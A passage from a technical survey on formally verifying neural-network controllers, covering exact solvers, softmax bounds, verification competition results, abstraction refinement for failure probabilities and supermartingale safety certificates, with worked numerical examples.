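Marabou and similar solvers check whether a network can produce an unwanted output anywhere in a region of states. The user supplies the network, the region and a description of the unwanted outputs, such as "forward has the highest score". The solver either returns a state in the region that produces such an output or proves that none exists. Marabou starts with linear constraints that only loosely link each neuron's input and output. When a candidate solution breaks the ReLU rule at some neuron, Marabou repairs the solution or considers the neuron's two modes separately.

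The solver determines exactly whether y can reach a given threshold, but it doesn't return a range for y. In the running example, it might return x = 0.95 for a threshold of 0.9, and it would prove that no x reaches 1.2. To find the maximum of y, one can repeat the query with different thresholds, halving the remaining interval each time. Starting from [0, 2], seven queries locate the maximum to within 0.016.

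Marzari and colleagues recommend these solvers for debugging, because a returned state shows where the controller picks the wrong action. An enclosure that overlaps the unwanted outputs gives no such example, and the network may never output any of the values in the overlap.

### From logits to action probabilities

Controllers that act at random usually convert logits to probabilities with the softmax function. If the logits are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of action j is

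pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zᵢ) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)),

where the first sum runs over all actions and the second over all actions except j. Softmax isn't piecewise linear, so the mixed-integer encoding can't handle it directly. But the second form shows that pⱼ rises with its own logit and falls with every other one. So if each logit zᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the highest possible pⱼ combines the highest logit for j with the lowest for the others, and the lowest possible pⱼ does the reverse:

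exp(lⱼ) / (exp(lⱼ) + Σ exp(uᵢ)) ≤ pⱼ ≤ exp(uⱼ) / (exp(uⱼ) + Σ exp(lᵢ)),

with both sums over the actions other than j.

Suppose the logit for "left" lies in [1, 3] and the logit for "right" in [0, 2]. The probability of "left" is then at least e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 0.27 and at most e³ / (e³ + e⁰) = 0.95.

Bacci and Parker's printed formula for the upper bound has 1 − lᵢ, apparently by mistake, where lᵢ should be. In the example, it gives e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88, but a state with logits of 3 and 0 picks "left" with probability 0.95, so 0.88 isn't an upper bound. Their program may not contain the mistake. If it does, some of its intervals could be too narrow, and the proof of their theorem would not cover the resulting failure bounds.

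The correct bounds can be very loose, because the extreme logits may never occur at the same state. Suppose the logit for "left" is always exactly 1 higher than the logit for "right". Then "left" has probability 0.73 at every state, but the two ranges above still give [0.27, 0.95]. Bounding the difference between the logits, instead of each logit separately, fixes this. The difference zᵢ − zⱼ is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so linear relaxation and mixed-integer programming can both bound it directly. Putting the smallest differences into the second form of pⱼ gives an upper bound, and putting in the largest gives a lower bound. Bounding differences also helps with controllers that pick the highest-scoring action, because one action can score higher than another at every state even when their separate ranges overlap.

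### Why exact answers can take very long

Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a given kind of output over a region is NP-hard. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest test set that illustrates why. Each of its 100 networks encodes a 3-SAT puzzle, which is solved by finding true-or-false values for some variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Each input between 0 and 1 stands for a variable. One output reaches 1 if the conditions hold, and a second output becomes positive if any input is neither 0 nor 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and keeps the second at or below 0. A method that always answered such questions quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

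The difficulty comes from the number of on-off patterns. A network with 128 ReLUs, like the one in the cruise-control test, has up to 2¹²⁸ of them, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Small regions are much easier to analyse because many of these patterns can't occur there. A ReLU whose incoming sum stays positive or stays negative across the region has only one mode.

Branch-and-bound first computes a quick bound for the whole region, usually by linear relaxation. The search ends if this bound proves the property or if a test input violates it. Otherwise, the method splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each half.

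Linear relaxation alone can't prove that the earlier network, y = ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 1), never exceeds 0.6, because it gives an upper limit of 0.75. After a split at x = 1, the second ReLU is off in the left half and on in the right half, and linear relaxation gives an upper limit of 0.5 in both. This proves the property with one split, whereas interval propagation would need more.

The method can split an input's range, as here, or split a neuron into its on and off cases. Splitting inputs works best when there are few of them, as in controllers with a handful of state variables. Splitting neurons suits image networks with thousands of inputs. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear on that piece and a linear program gives an exact answer. The search therefore always ends in principle, but in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

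### The tools in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, won in both years. Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best tools were converging on this design, and Ladner and colleagues report the same for 2026. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The table shows the top four tools and a deliberately simple one.

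| Tool | Problems solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, tries linear relaxation once with fixed slopes and once with optimised ones, and then stops. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Some of this gap is due to SuperSimple running without a graphics processor, but most of it probably comes from the lack of branching. Proving that no unsafe input exists usually takes a lot more work than finding one, which is often easy.

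Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the second-place tool, in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It had no incorrect results, although the contest can't catch every mistake. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. To catch more errors, one test set contains networks with counterexamples that are hard to find, so a claimed proof there probably points to a bug.

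SobolBox, one of the tools in the contest, estimates output ranges from samples, and its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". An IMDP built on such ranges would lose its guarantee.

The contest's networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but size alone doesn't determine difficulty. The regions for large image networks are often tiny, and some fairly small networks are still hard. In an evaluation for one proposed test set, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about image classifiers (5%), with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question.

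Controllers are often easier to verify. The ACAS Xu test set has 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Some of its 186 problems originally took days, and some never finished. The 2025 contest allowed 116 seconds for each. Marzari and colleagues found that many tools now perform similarly on one of the ACAS Xu properties. On controllers for tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, methods based on bound propagation began to outperform exact solvers as the number of problems grew. The contest also includes neural certificate functions, which a later section covers.

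### Training a controller that is easier to bound

The difficulty also depends on how the network was trained. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) train controllers to respond similarly to similar states. At each training step, their method surrounds the current state with a box that represents sensor error. It passes the box through the network to compute a set that encloses all the resulting actions. It then updates the network to improve the action at the centre of the set and to shrink the set.

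The method represents these sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points you can reach by starting at a centre and adding a list of vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. Neurons that share a vector vary together, so the enclosure keeps some of the dependence between neurons that plain intervals lose.

Wendl and colleagues could verify these controllers for sensor errors up to 9 times larger than with the other training methods they tested. They verified a lower limit on the total reward in the worst case. The factor of 9 refers to the size of the error box, not a reduction in failure probability. One of the other methods was adversarial training, which exposes the controller to individual bad inputs. Controllers trained that way held up well against the kind of attack they had seen, but their guaranteed performance was no better than with standard training.

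The biggest practical gain may be faster verification. In a task where a robot steers around an obstacle, the tool CORA took 423 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2 seconds to verify the set-trained one. Two other tools could verify only the set-trained controller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same times for CORA on this task, 412 and 2.3 seconds.

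Shrinking the action set can make a controller perform worse, because the smallest possible set belongs to a controller whose output doesn't depend on its sensors. In a drone test, the version that penalised only the action set was the most robust but reached its goal more slowly. The faster of the two versions took about 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to train as the standard method. Training this way guarantees nothing by itself, so the finished controller still needs verification.

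### From single decisions to whole runs

Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by the type of guarantee they give (formal or probabilistic), its strength, and how much time it covers. A step-wise method checks single decisions, while a multi-step method proves that no run from a given set of starting states reaches an unsafe state. Almost all the formal methods in their table are step-wise, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou.

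A controller can pass a step-wise check at every state and still crash, even without small errors that build up. Suppose a car travels 10 metres per time step, and each step of braking reduces this by 2 metres. A rule requires the controller to brake whenever a wall is 15 metres away or less, and a solver proves that the network always obeys it. A car that starts braking at 15 metres would need 18 metres for its next three steps (8, then 6, then 4), so it hits the wall. The proof is correct, but the rule is too weak, and the solver can't detect this because it has no model of how the car moves.

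The result can also depend on assumptions outside the network, such as how a pilot responds to its advice. Sasaki and colleagues describe a test with nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending at one of four speeds. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten steps. If the pilot follows the advice with a middling acceleration each time, CORA proves that the requirement is met for the two slower descents and finds violations for the two faster ones. If the pilot always picks the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together, the proof succeeds only for the slowest descent.

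To cover whole runs, an analysis has to combine the network's bounds with a model of the environment, as the IMDP recursion does for failure probabilities. The enclosure of one step's outcomes is the starting region for the next, so any looseness in the bounds carries over. In another test in the same report, a controller with two layers of 256 neurons has to keep a spacecraft below a speed limit for 40 seconds while docking. The simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure of the possible states grew so quickly that the tool could neither prove the controller safe nor show it was unsafe.

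## Tightening the bounds by splitting regions and checking counterexamples

The pessimistic and optimistic bounds for the robot's starting region A were 0.06 and 0.005, and the safety limit of 0.05 lies between them. To reach a verdict, the analysis has to bring the bounds closer together. It usually does this by refinement, which means splitting regions and solving the model again. The full loop is:

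1. Build the abstraction and compute the bounds for each starting region.
2. Certify every starting region whose pessimistic bound is at or below the safety limit.
3. If the lower bound on the worst start is above the limit, report the controller as unsafe and stop.
4. If any starting region is still undecided, split some regions and return to step 1.

The loop may never end on its own. For example, if a starting state has a failure probability of exactly 0.05, a pessimistic bound that is even slightly loose will exceed the limit there. Practical tools therefore also stop at a time limit or a minimum region size.

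### Refining the robot example

Suppose the analysis splits A into two regions. From A1, the robot enters the corridor with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and from A2, with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3. The collision probability in corridor B is still between 0.05 and 0.2, so the pessimistic bounds are

U(A1) = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and U(A2) = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

This certifies A1 but leaves A2 undecided, and the remaining looseness is in the corridor. Cutting A2 into smaller pieces doesn't help as long as B stays whole, because one piece will always contain the start with an entry probability of 0.3, and the calculation will multiply that by 0.2.

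Next, we split B into B1, where the collision probability is between 0.05 and 0.12, and B2, where it is between 0.12 and 0.2. Suppose that runs starting in A2 can lead to B1 but never to B2. Then U(A2) = 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036. The bound for A as a whole is 0.04, which comes from A1, so all of A meets the limit. The robot is no safer than before, since only the analysis has changed.

With a different robot, the same loop could instead show that the limit is broken. Suppose one piece of A2 has entry probabilities between 0.28 and 0.3, and always leads to a part of the corridor where the collision probability is between 0.18 and 0.2. The optimistic bound for that piece is 0.28 × 0.18 = 0.0504, so every start in it breaks the limit.

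### MOSAIC and its successor

Bacci and Parker's 2020 paper introduced MOSAIC, an early program that applied this loop to neural controllers with random faults. It represents regions as boxes and splits them.

While building the model, MOSAIC splits each region until the controller takes the same action throughout each piece. It adds a layer to the network whose output is negative wherever the controller picks a given action and positive elsewhere. Branch-and-bound then determines the sign of this output, halving each undecided box across its longest side, down to a chosen precision.

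After solving the model, MOSAIC splits the starting regions whose bounds are too high and rebuilds the part of the model that follows from them. It builds each later region to enclose the places where an earlier one leads, so a smaller starting region usually produces smaller later regions. In the robot example, splitting A2 would therefore also tighten the analysis of the corridor.

At MOSAIC's horizon of 7 steps, 50 rounds of refinement increased the pendulum model from about 160,000 regions to 225,000 and revealed new areas of starting states with a failure bound of zero. The pendulum took roughly 50 minutes, and the cart-pole, which had about 75,000 regions, took roughly 30.

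For the randomised controllers in the 2022 paper by Bacci and Parker, splitting a region rarely produces pieces with constant behaviour. The newer method instead splits a region until the spread between the lowest and highest probability of each action is small enough, using a cross-entropy measure to decide where to cut. It also allows regions with slanted sides, which can matter more than the number of regions.

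### How errors grow from step to step

Splitting has to make up for errors that accumulate over a run. For example, if each step rotates a square of states with sides of length 1 by 45 degrees, an analysis that can only use upright squares has to enclose the rotated square in one with sides of √2, or about 1.41. At the next step it has to treat that whole larger square as reachable, so the enclosure's sides grow to 2. After 7 steps they are about 11 times as long as the true square's, and after 20 steps they are 1,024 times as long.

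Cutting the starting square into smaller squares helps because each enclosure starts smaller, but keeping each enclosure no larger than the original square after 20 steps would take about a million pieces. An octagon, a region whose sides can also run diagonally, encloses the rotating square exactly at every step without any splitting. Octagons take more computation because with d state variables they can have 2d² sides, while a box has 2d. For the four variables of the cart-pole, that is 32 sides instead of 8.

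Bacci and Parker (2022) tested a controller that has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. From the larger of two sets of starting states, the pessimistic bound was 0.63 with rectangles and 0 with octagons. This is probably because the ball's next height depends on its speed, so a rectangle of heights and speeds becomes a slanted shape after one step, and an octagon can fit that shape more closely.

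The gap between 0.63 and 0 also comes partly from a shortcut. Whenever a new region lay entirely inside an earlier one, the program reused the earlier one to keep the model small. This is sound, but it adds states that the ball could not have reached at that point. Without the shortcut, rectangles gave a bound of 0.006.

The cruise-control bounds ranged from 0.031 to 0.62 for similar reasons. For the pendulum, the 2022 method gave a bound of 0.057 over 6 steps, which would be slightly too high to meet a limit of 0.05.

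### How the number of regions grows

The number of regions rises steeply with the number of state variables. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, analyse a heating system with one temperature per room. They divide each temperature range into 12 parts and add one region for all the unsafe states, which gives 145 regions for two rooms, 1,729 for three and 20,737 for four. By the same rule, ten rooms would need about 62 billion.

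Refining an even grid takes just as much computation. Halving the width of every region multiplies the number of regions by 4 with two variables, by 16 with four, and by 1,024 with ten. Splitting only the regions where the bounds are loose avoids much of this computation, but not always. Marzari and colleagues describe the trade-off between precision and scale as especially severe for controllers with many inputs.

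One way to reduce the work is to design the controller around the regions. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the continuous state space into a finite number of "decision units" before training. The network learns to act on the units instead of exact states, so all the states in a unit get the same action probabilities. Running the network once per unit gives those probabilities exactly, so the analysis doesn't have to bound the network's outputs over a region.

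The units also make it easier to reuse regions, so the model grows more slowly with the horizon. Yang and colleagues compute two types of upper bound on the failure probability. In their experiments, these bounds were tighter than those of the previous best method, over longer horizons and with less computing time. However, the approach can't certify an existing controller that was trained on exact states, and the regions still have to cover a space that grows with every added variable.

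### Regions defined by predicates

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) presents a method for computing upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure over unlimited time. The method applies to systems whose state variables are whole numbers within fixed ranges. The network picks one action in each state, but the action's outcome can be random. The environment may also have choices, and the analysis assumes the worst ones, so the bounds are on Vmax from the worst permitted start.

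The method defines its regions by predicates, which are conditions on the state such as x + y ≤ 1. Two states belong to the same region if they satisfy the same predicates. The analysis starts with two regions, safe and unsafe, defined by a single predicate. Each new predicate splits every region in which some states satisfy it and others don't. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ regions, although many combinations may be impossible.

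To build the model, a solver checks which moves between regions can happen. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The solver searches region R for a state in which the network picks this action and the two outcomes land in a given pair of regions. If it finds one, the model gets a transition from R to that pair, with the same probabilities. If the network never picks the action in R, the model has no such transition.

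This last condition makes it an abstraction of the system under the policy, rather than of the environment alone. Checking the condition takes a lot of computation because the solver, Marabou, has to account for every ReLU in the network. Some faster approximate checks reduce the number of exact queries.

A search algorithm then finds the highest failure probability in the model over all the starting regions. This is a pessimistic bound, so the controller is safe if the bound is at or below the safety limit.

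### Real and spurious counterexamples

If the bound is above the limit, the search also returns an abstract counterexample. This consists of a starting region, together with choices in the model that give a failure probability above the limit. The failures follow certain paths, each of which is a sequence of regions that ends in the failure set. The real system may be unable to reproduce them, in which case the counterexample is spurious. Vinzent and colleagues distinguish four causes:

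- **An impossible path.** No real run can follow the path, whatever actions the controller takes. For example, a run may enter a region only at its left edge, while the next move on the path is possible only from its right edge.
- **A path that the controller avoids.** A real run could follow the path, but only if the network chose different actions.
- **Too little probability from any one start.** Each path is possible, but different paths need different starting states, so their probabilities don't add up.
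- **Too little probability from any one start under this controller.** Some start would allow enough of the paths with other actions, but not with the actions that the network picks.

The last two causes arise only in systems with randomness. A single real path to failure proves that the controller is unsafe in a deterministic system, but the proof usually needs several paths in a random one, because each may account for only a small part of the failure probability.

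The earlier coin example shows why these paths must share a starting state. Suppose the cart starts at a whole-number position from 0 to 9, and crashes on track C from positions 0 to 4 and on track D from 5 to 9. The failing paths through C and D each have probability 0.5, and each can really happen from some start. Adding their probabilities would give the same false lower bound of 1 as max-min, although no start allows both paths. With a limit of 0.7, the analysis would wrongly report the controller as unsafe.

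To get a valid lower bound, the method collects failing paths, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds the limit. It then searches for the starting state that allows the largest total. This search initially ignores the network, which takes much less computation and still rules out many spurious counterexamples. If some starting state still gives a total above the limit, the method checks whether the network's actions can produce all the chosen paths from the same starting state. If they can, the failure probability from that state is at least the total, and the controller is unsafe.

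This final check tests only one set of paths, and it can fail even though another set would have worked. The method then treats a real counterexample as spurious and keeps refining, which takes longer but can't lead to a false verdict.

### Learning where to split

A spurious counterexample shows where the model is too coarse. If the controller never follows the counterexample's path, some region on that path must contain two kinds of states: those that a run along the path can reach, and those where the network takes the next action on the path. The method adds predicates that separate these two kinds of states. Over many rounds, the predicates trace the boundary where the network switches from one action to another.

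If the paths have no start in common, the method picks a start for each path and adds predicates that separate these starts. In the cart example, it might pick position 2 for the crash on track C and position 7 for the crash on track D, and add the predicate "position ≤ 2". Starts from 0 to 2 now have a bound of 0.5. The region from 3 to 9 still contains some starts that can lead to a crash on track C and others that can lead to a crash on track D, so its bound stays at 1. If the next pair is 4 and 6, the new predicate is "position ≤ 4", and the bound falls to 0.5 everywhere.

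Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop always ends with a correct verdict, because each round separates at least two states that were in the same region and the system has finitely many states. In the worst case, the loop continues until every state has its own region, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an answer in a reasonable time.

The method can also search for the failure probability without a limit from the user. It starts with a limit of 0. When it finds a real counterexample, it records the lower bound and, if that bound exceeds the limit, raises the limit. When the pessimistic bound is at or below the limit, the method lowers the limit. By default, the limit moves in steps of 0.05, and the search ends when the two bounds are at most 0.05 apart. The method keeps the predicates when the limit changes, and a user who stops the search early still gets a valid pair of bounds.

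Checking a single limit directly can be faster than running the search. For one network, verifying a limit of 0.5 took 399 seconds directly and 1,145 seconds as part of the search. For another, the direct check ran out of time or memory, while the search verified the same limit in 2,056 seconds.

### What the predicate method could solve

The experiments covered 32 instances of three planning problems. In one, the controller stacks blocks that sometimes drop onto the table, and it fails if too many blocks are on the table at once. In another, a truck that loads more than one package may drop one. The third is a sliding-tile puzzle in which a tile may slip into an unsafe position. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each, and every run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

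| Result | Instances | Typical bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, failure almost certain from the worst start | 10 | [0.95, 1] |
| Finished, intermediate failure probability | 6 | [0.17, 0.19], [0.25, 0.27] |
| Unfinished, gap below 0.3 | 5 | [0.34, 0.42], [0.86, 1] |
| Unfinished, wide gap | 11 | [0.1, 1] in ten of them |

The method finished on half of the instances. The bounds of [0.17, 0.19] were for a network with 64 neurons per layer and took just over two hours. The pessimistic bound was high in that instance because of the controller rather than the analysis, since the lower bound shows that the controller fails with a probability of at least 0.17 from its worst start. None of the 32 pessimistic bounds was below 0.19, so these tests provide little evidence of how well the method certifies controllers that seldom fail.

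Listing paths one by one becomes impractical when the risk of failure is spread over a great many unlikely paths. In eight instances the method had to collect more than 10,000 paths, and six of those runs didn't finish. In the truck problem, however, almost all the time spent on counterexamples went into checking whether the network would follow individual paths.

Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general-purpose model checkers, translating each network into their input languages. Only Storm solved anything. It took 180 seconds on one instance, while the new method took less than 80. The translations were straightforward, and some tools could only handle a rounded version of the network. A better encoding might improve the results, but general model checkers can't yet replace a method built for neural networks.

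### When finer regions give looser bounds

The proof that the predicate method terminates assumes a finite number of states. With continuous states, splitting regions may never make the bounds converge. It can even widen the gap between them, as Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) point out in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*.

The following example adapts one from their 2025 paper. Random noise moves a robot from region R to one of six neighbouring regions in a row, s₁ to s₆. The analysis divides the possible noise values into five cells, each with probability 0.2. Noise in the first cell takes the robot to s₁ or s₂, depending on the robot's exact state and the exact noise value. The second cell leads to s₂ or s₃, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to s₅ or s₆. Suppose failure is certain from s₁, s₂ and s₃, and impossible from the other three.

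The first two noise cells always lead to failure, the last two never do, and the middle one may or may not. The failure probability is therefore between 0.4 and 0.6.

A common way to build an IMDP from such information is to count noise cells. The lower limit for a successor region is the total probability of the cells that always land inside it, and the upper limit is the total for those that can land inside it. If the analysis merges s₁ to s₃ into one region and s₄ to s₆ into another, both regions get the interval [0.4, 0.6], and the bounds on failure are 0.4 and 0.6.

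With six separate regions, no noise cell is certain to land in any particular one, so every lower limit is 0. The upper limits are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first three add up to 1, so the IMDP allows the robot to fail with probability 1. The last three also add up to 1, so it also allows the robot to stay safe with probability 1. The bounds have widened to 0 and 1 because the finer model no longer records that some noise cells always land somewhere in the first three regions.

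Leaving the regions merged works here only because all the states in each region have the same risk. Usually the risk varies within a region, so the analysis has to separate the states to find out which are safe.

### Keeping the outcomes together

The 2025 paper by Gracia and Lahijanian solves this problem by using a set-valued Markov decision process in place of an IMDP. For each noise cell c, this model records its exact probability P(c) and the set of regions where it can land. Only the choice within that set stays open. For a fixed controller, the pessimistic recursion becomes

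U(R, k) = Σ P(c) × max U(R′, k − 1),

where the sum runs over the noise cells and the maximum runs over the regions R′ that cell c can reach from R. The optimistic recursion uses the minimum and L instead.

In the example, this gives bounds of 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0.6 and 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 0.4, even with six separate regions. With 101 noise cells and 102 regions in a row, the same pattern of overlaps, and failure certain from the first half of the regions, only the middle cell is uncertain. The bounds are then less than 0.01 apart, while the intervals would still give 0 and 1.

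Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, with the same regions and noise cells, the set-valued bounds are at least as tight as the interval bounds. They also tested an intermediate model, which adds probability intervals for groups of neighbouring regions. The table compares intervals with sets for the heating system, where the controller is fixed. The bounds apply to the probability of safely reaching a target temperature range, and the gap between them would be the same for the probability of not doing so.

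| Rooms | Regions | Average gap, intervals | Average gap, sets | Solving time, intervals | Solving time, sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.05 s | 0.13 s |
| 3 | 1,729 | 0.066 | 0.015 | 1.6 s | 5.9 s |
| 4 | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 67 s | 409 s |

For four rooms, the set-valued model took six times as long to solve but cut the gap by a factor of seven. It used 0.54 GB of memory instead of 0.20 GB. The intermediate model had a worse gap, at 0.102, and a worse solving time, at 110 minutes.

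### A condition for the gap to close

The 2026 paper by Gracia and Lahijanian gives a general condition that guarantees refinement will work. For each region and action, an abstraction allows a set of probability distributions over the next region. The paper measures the difference between two of these distributions by their Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one into the other. For instance, moving a probability of 0.2 over a distance of 3 takes an effort of 0.6. The abstraction's ambiguity is the largest Wasserstein distance between any two distributions it allows for the same region and action.

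If the ambiguity shrinks to zero as the regions shrink, both bounds converge to the true probability from every starting state, for any finite horizon. An algorithm that keeps refining will then bring the gap between them below any positive target in finite time. Set-valued models meet this condition because each noise cell's probability can only move within a small neighbourhood, which shrinks along with the regions and the noise cells.

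Intervals built by counting noise cells don't always meet the condition. If nearby states in some set move further apart in one step, the states reached from a small region there may never fit inside a single region of the same size. The lower limits can then stay at 0, as in the example, however fine the grid becomes. Gracia and Lahijanian construct a system where the bounds remain at 0 and 1 under every refinement. Treating the whole target set as one region doesn't remove the problem, which can occur one step earlier among states with different chances of reaching the target.

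In a test on a one-room heating problem over 20 steps, the set-valued bounds were within 0.02 of each other after eight rounds of refinement, with 1,280 regions and 256 noise cells. The interval bounds didn't improve.

This problem comes from how the intervals are built, and other constructions can avoid it. For some simpler systems, such as those with Gaussian noise added at each step, one can compute the tightest interval for every transition, and the bounds then converge. Even intervals built by counting often improve in practice. In a vehicle test from the 2025 paper, increasing the number of regions from 901 to 5,626 reduced the average gap from 0.156 to 0.048 with intervals, and from 0.083 to 0.020 with sets.

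The convergence theorem also has conditions that a neural controller can break. It assumes that the noise is bounded and spreads the next state smoothly, and that a small change in the current state causes at most a proportionally small change in the next one. The theorem is about finding the best controller for a system, so applying it to a trained network would require treating the network as part of the system. A network that outputs a steering angle can satisfy the assumption about small changes, but one that picks the highest-scoring action generally can't, because its action changes abruptly at the boundary between two choices.

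The theorem also does not specify how many regions are needed to reach a given gap. In a test with a three-variable vehicle model and 27,001 regions, the average gap with sets was 0.558 when the analysis used 37 noise cells. Using 101 cells reduced the gap to 0.260, still about five times a safety limit of 0.05, and more than doubled the solving time to 24 minutes.

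## Functions that bound the risk from every state over unlimited time

Most of the methods so far follow a run step by step, which limited Bacci and Parker to horizons of 20 steps or fewer. A certificate function instead assigns a number to every state. If those numbers satisfy a few conditions on single steps, they bound the risk of failure over any number of steps.

### Sets that a run never leaves

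The simplest version is for systems without randomness. An inductive invariant is a set of states with three properties:

- It contains every permitted start.
- It contains no failing state.
- From any state in the set, the next state is in the set too.

A run that starts in the set is still there after one step, and therefore after two, and so on, so it never fails.

The earlier car travels 10 metres per time step at full speed, and each step of braking reduces this by 2 metres. It therefore needs 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20 metres to stop from full speed. A controller that brakes whenever the wall is 30 metres away or less never leaves the set of states where the wall is further away than the car's stopping distance. If the wall is more than 30 metres away, one more step at full speed still leaves over 20 metres. Once the car brakes, each step reduces its distance to the wall and its stopping distance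 by the same amount. The earlier rule, which brakes at 15 metres, can leave the set. A car at full speed 25 metres from the wall starts in the set, but after one more step it is 15 metres from the wall and still needs 20 metres to stop.

A neural network can describe such a set as the states where its output is at most 0. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train such networks for fixed controllers, then use mixed-integer programming to prove that the set contains no failing state and that no step leads out of it. Their verified sets contained about 97% of the truly safe states for a pendulum with two state variables and 70% for a robot arm with six, but only 45% for a cart-pole with four. They counted a state as truly safe if a simulated run from it had no violation in 100 steps. The certificates don't prove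 that the controller is safe from the truly safe states outside these sets.

### Certificates for random systems

With randomness, a run may have a small chance of leaving any useful set, so the certificate has to bound a probability. A supermartingale certificate, also known as a stochastic barrier function, is a function B with three properties:

- B(s) ≥ 0 for every state s.
- B(s) ≥ 1 for every state s in the failure set.
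- From any state s outside the failure set, the expected value of B at the next state is at most B(s).

The failure probability from s over unlimited time is then at most B(s). To see why, follow a run from s and freeze the value of B if the run fails. By the third property, the expected value never rises, so after n steps it is still at most B(s). Failed runs have a value of at least 1, and all other runs have a value of at least 0. The expected value is therefore at least the probability that the run has failed, which gives

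P(failure within n steps) ≤ B(s).

The right side doesn't depend on n, so the bound holds for any number of steps. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which applies to any non-negative quantity whose expected value never rises. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ.

The true failure probability V is a certificate because it equals 1 on the failure set and equals its expected value at the next state everywhere else. Every certificate is an upper bound on V, so V is the smallest one.

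In the robot example, the pessimistic values from the IMDP also form a certificate, with 0.06 in the starting region, 0.2 in the corridor, 1 after a collision and 0 after a safe finish. But a certificate can vary within a region. For the earlier robot, which fails with probability 0.03 from some starts and 0.02 from others, B can equal these probabilities at those starts, which meets the limit of 0.05 without splitting the corridor.

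### A loose certificate and a tighter one

Suppose the state is a positive number x, such as the size of a tracking error. Each step multiplies x by 0.5 or by 1.4, with equal chance, and the system fails if x reaches 10.

The function B(x) = x/10 is a certificate. It reaches 1 at x = 10, and one step multiplies its expected value by (0.5 + 1.4) / 2 = 0.95. From x = 1, the failure probability is therefore at most 0.1.

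The function B(x) = (x/10)^1.46 also qualifies, because one step multiplies its expected value by (0.5^1.46 + 1.4^1.46) / 2 = 0.999. It gives a bound of 0.035 from x = 1. An exponent of 1.47 is too high, because it makes the expected value rise slightly.

Both bounds are true, but only the second meets a safety limit of 0.05. Any multiple of x that reaches 1 at x = 10 is at least 0.1 at x = 1, so a search restricted to multiples of x cannot show that starting at x = 1 meets the limit. Setting B = 1 everywhere satisfies all three conditions for any system, but it gives only the trivial bound that the risk is at most 1.

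Sometimes no useful certificate exists for unlimited time. For example, unbounded noise can make eventual failure certain, and B must then be at least 1 everywhere. One can instead allow the expected value of B to rise by a small amount c at each step. The same argument bounds the failure probability over k steps by B(s) + c × k. With B(s) = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, this bound stays within the limit of 0.05 for 400 steps.

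### Learning a certificate and checking it

Guessing a formula is rarely possible for a system with a neural controller, so researchers train a second network to be the certificate. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, describe the usual loop:

1. The learner trains B on a set of sample states, with a penalty wherever B violates one of the conditions.
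2. The verifier checks the conditions for all states.
3. If the check succeeds, B is a certificate and the loop stops. Otherwise the verifier adds the states where it found violations to the training set, and the loop returns to step 1.

The loop can keep the controller fixed or train it together with the certificate. Their version also proves that the run reaches a goal, which requires the expected value of B to fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until it does.

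The conditions on the starting states and the failure set only require bounds on B over small boxes, which the methods for bounding neural networks provide. The condition on the expected value is harder to check, because a network's expected output under random noise usually has no formula. The verifier divides the possible noise values into cells, finds the highest value B can take in each, weights it by the size of the cell, and adds up the results. The sum is an upper bound on the expected value from one state.

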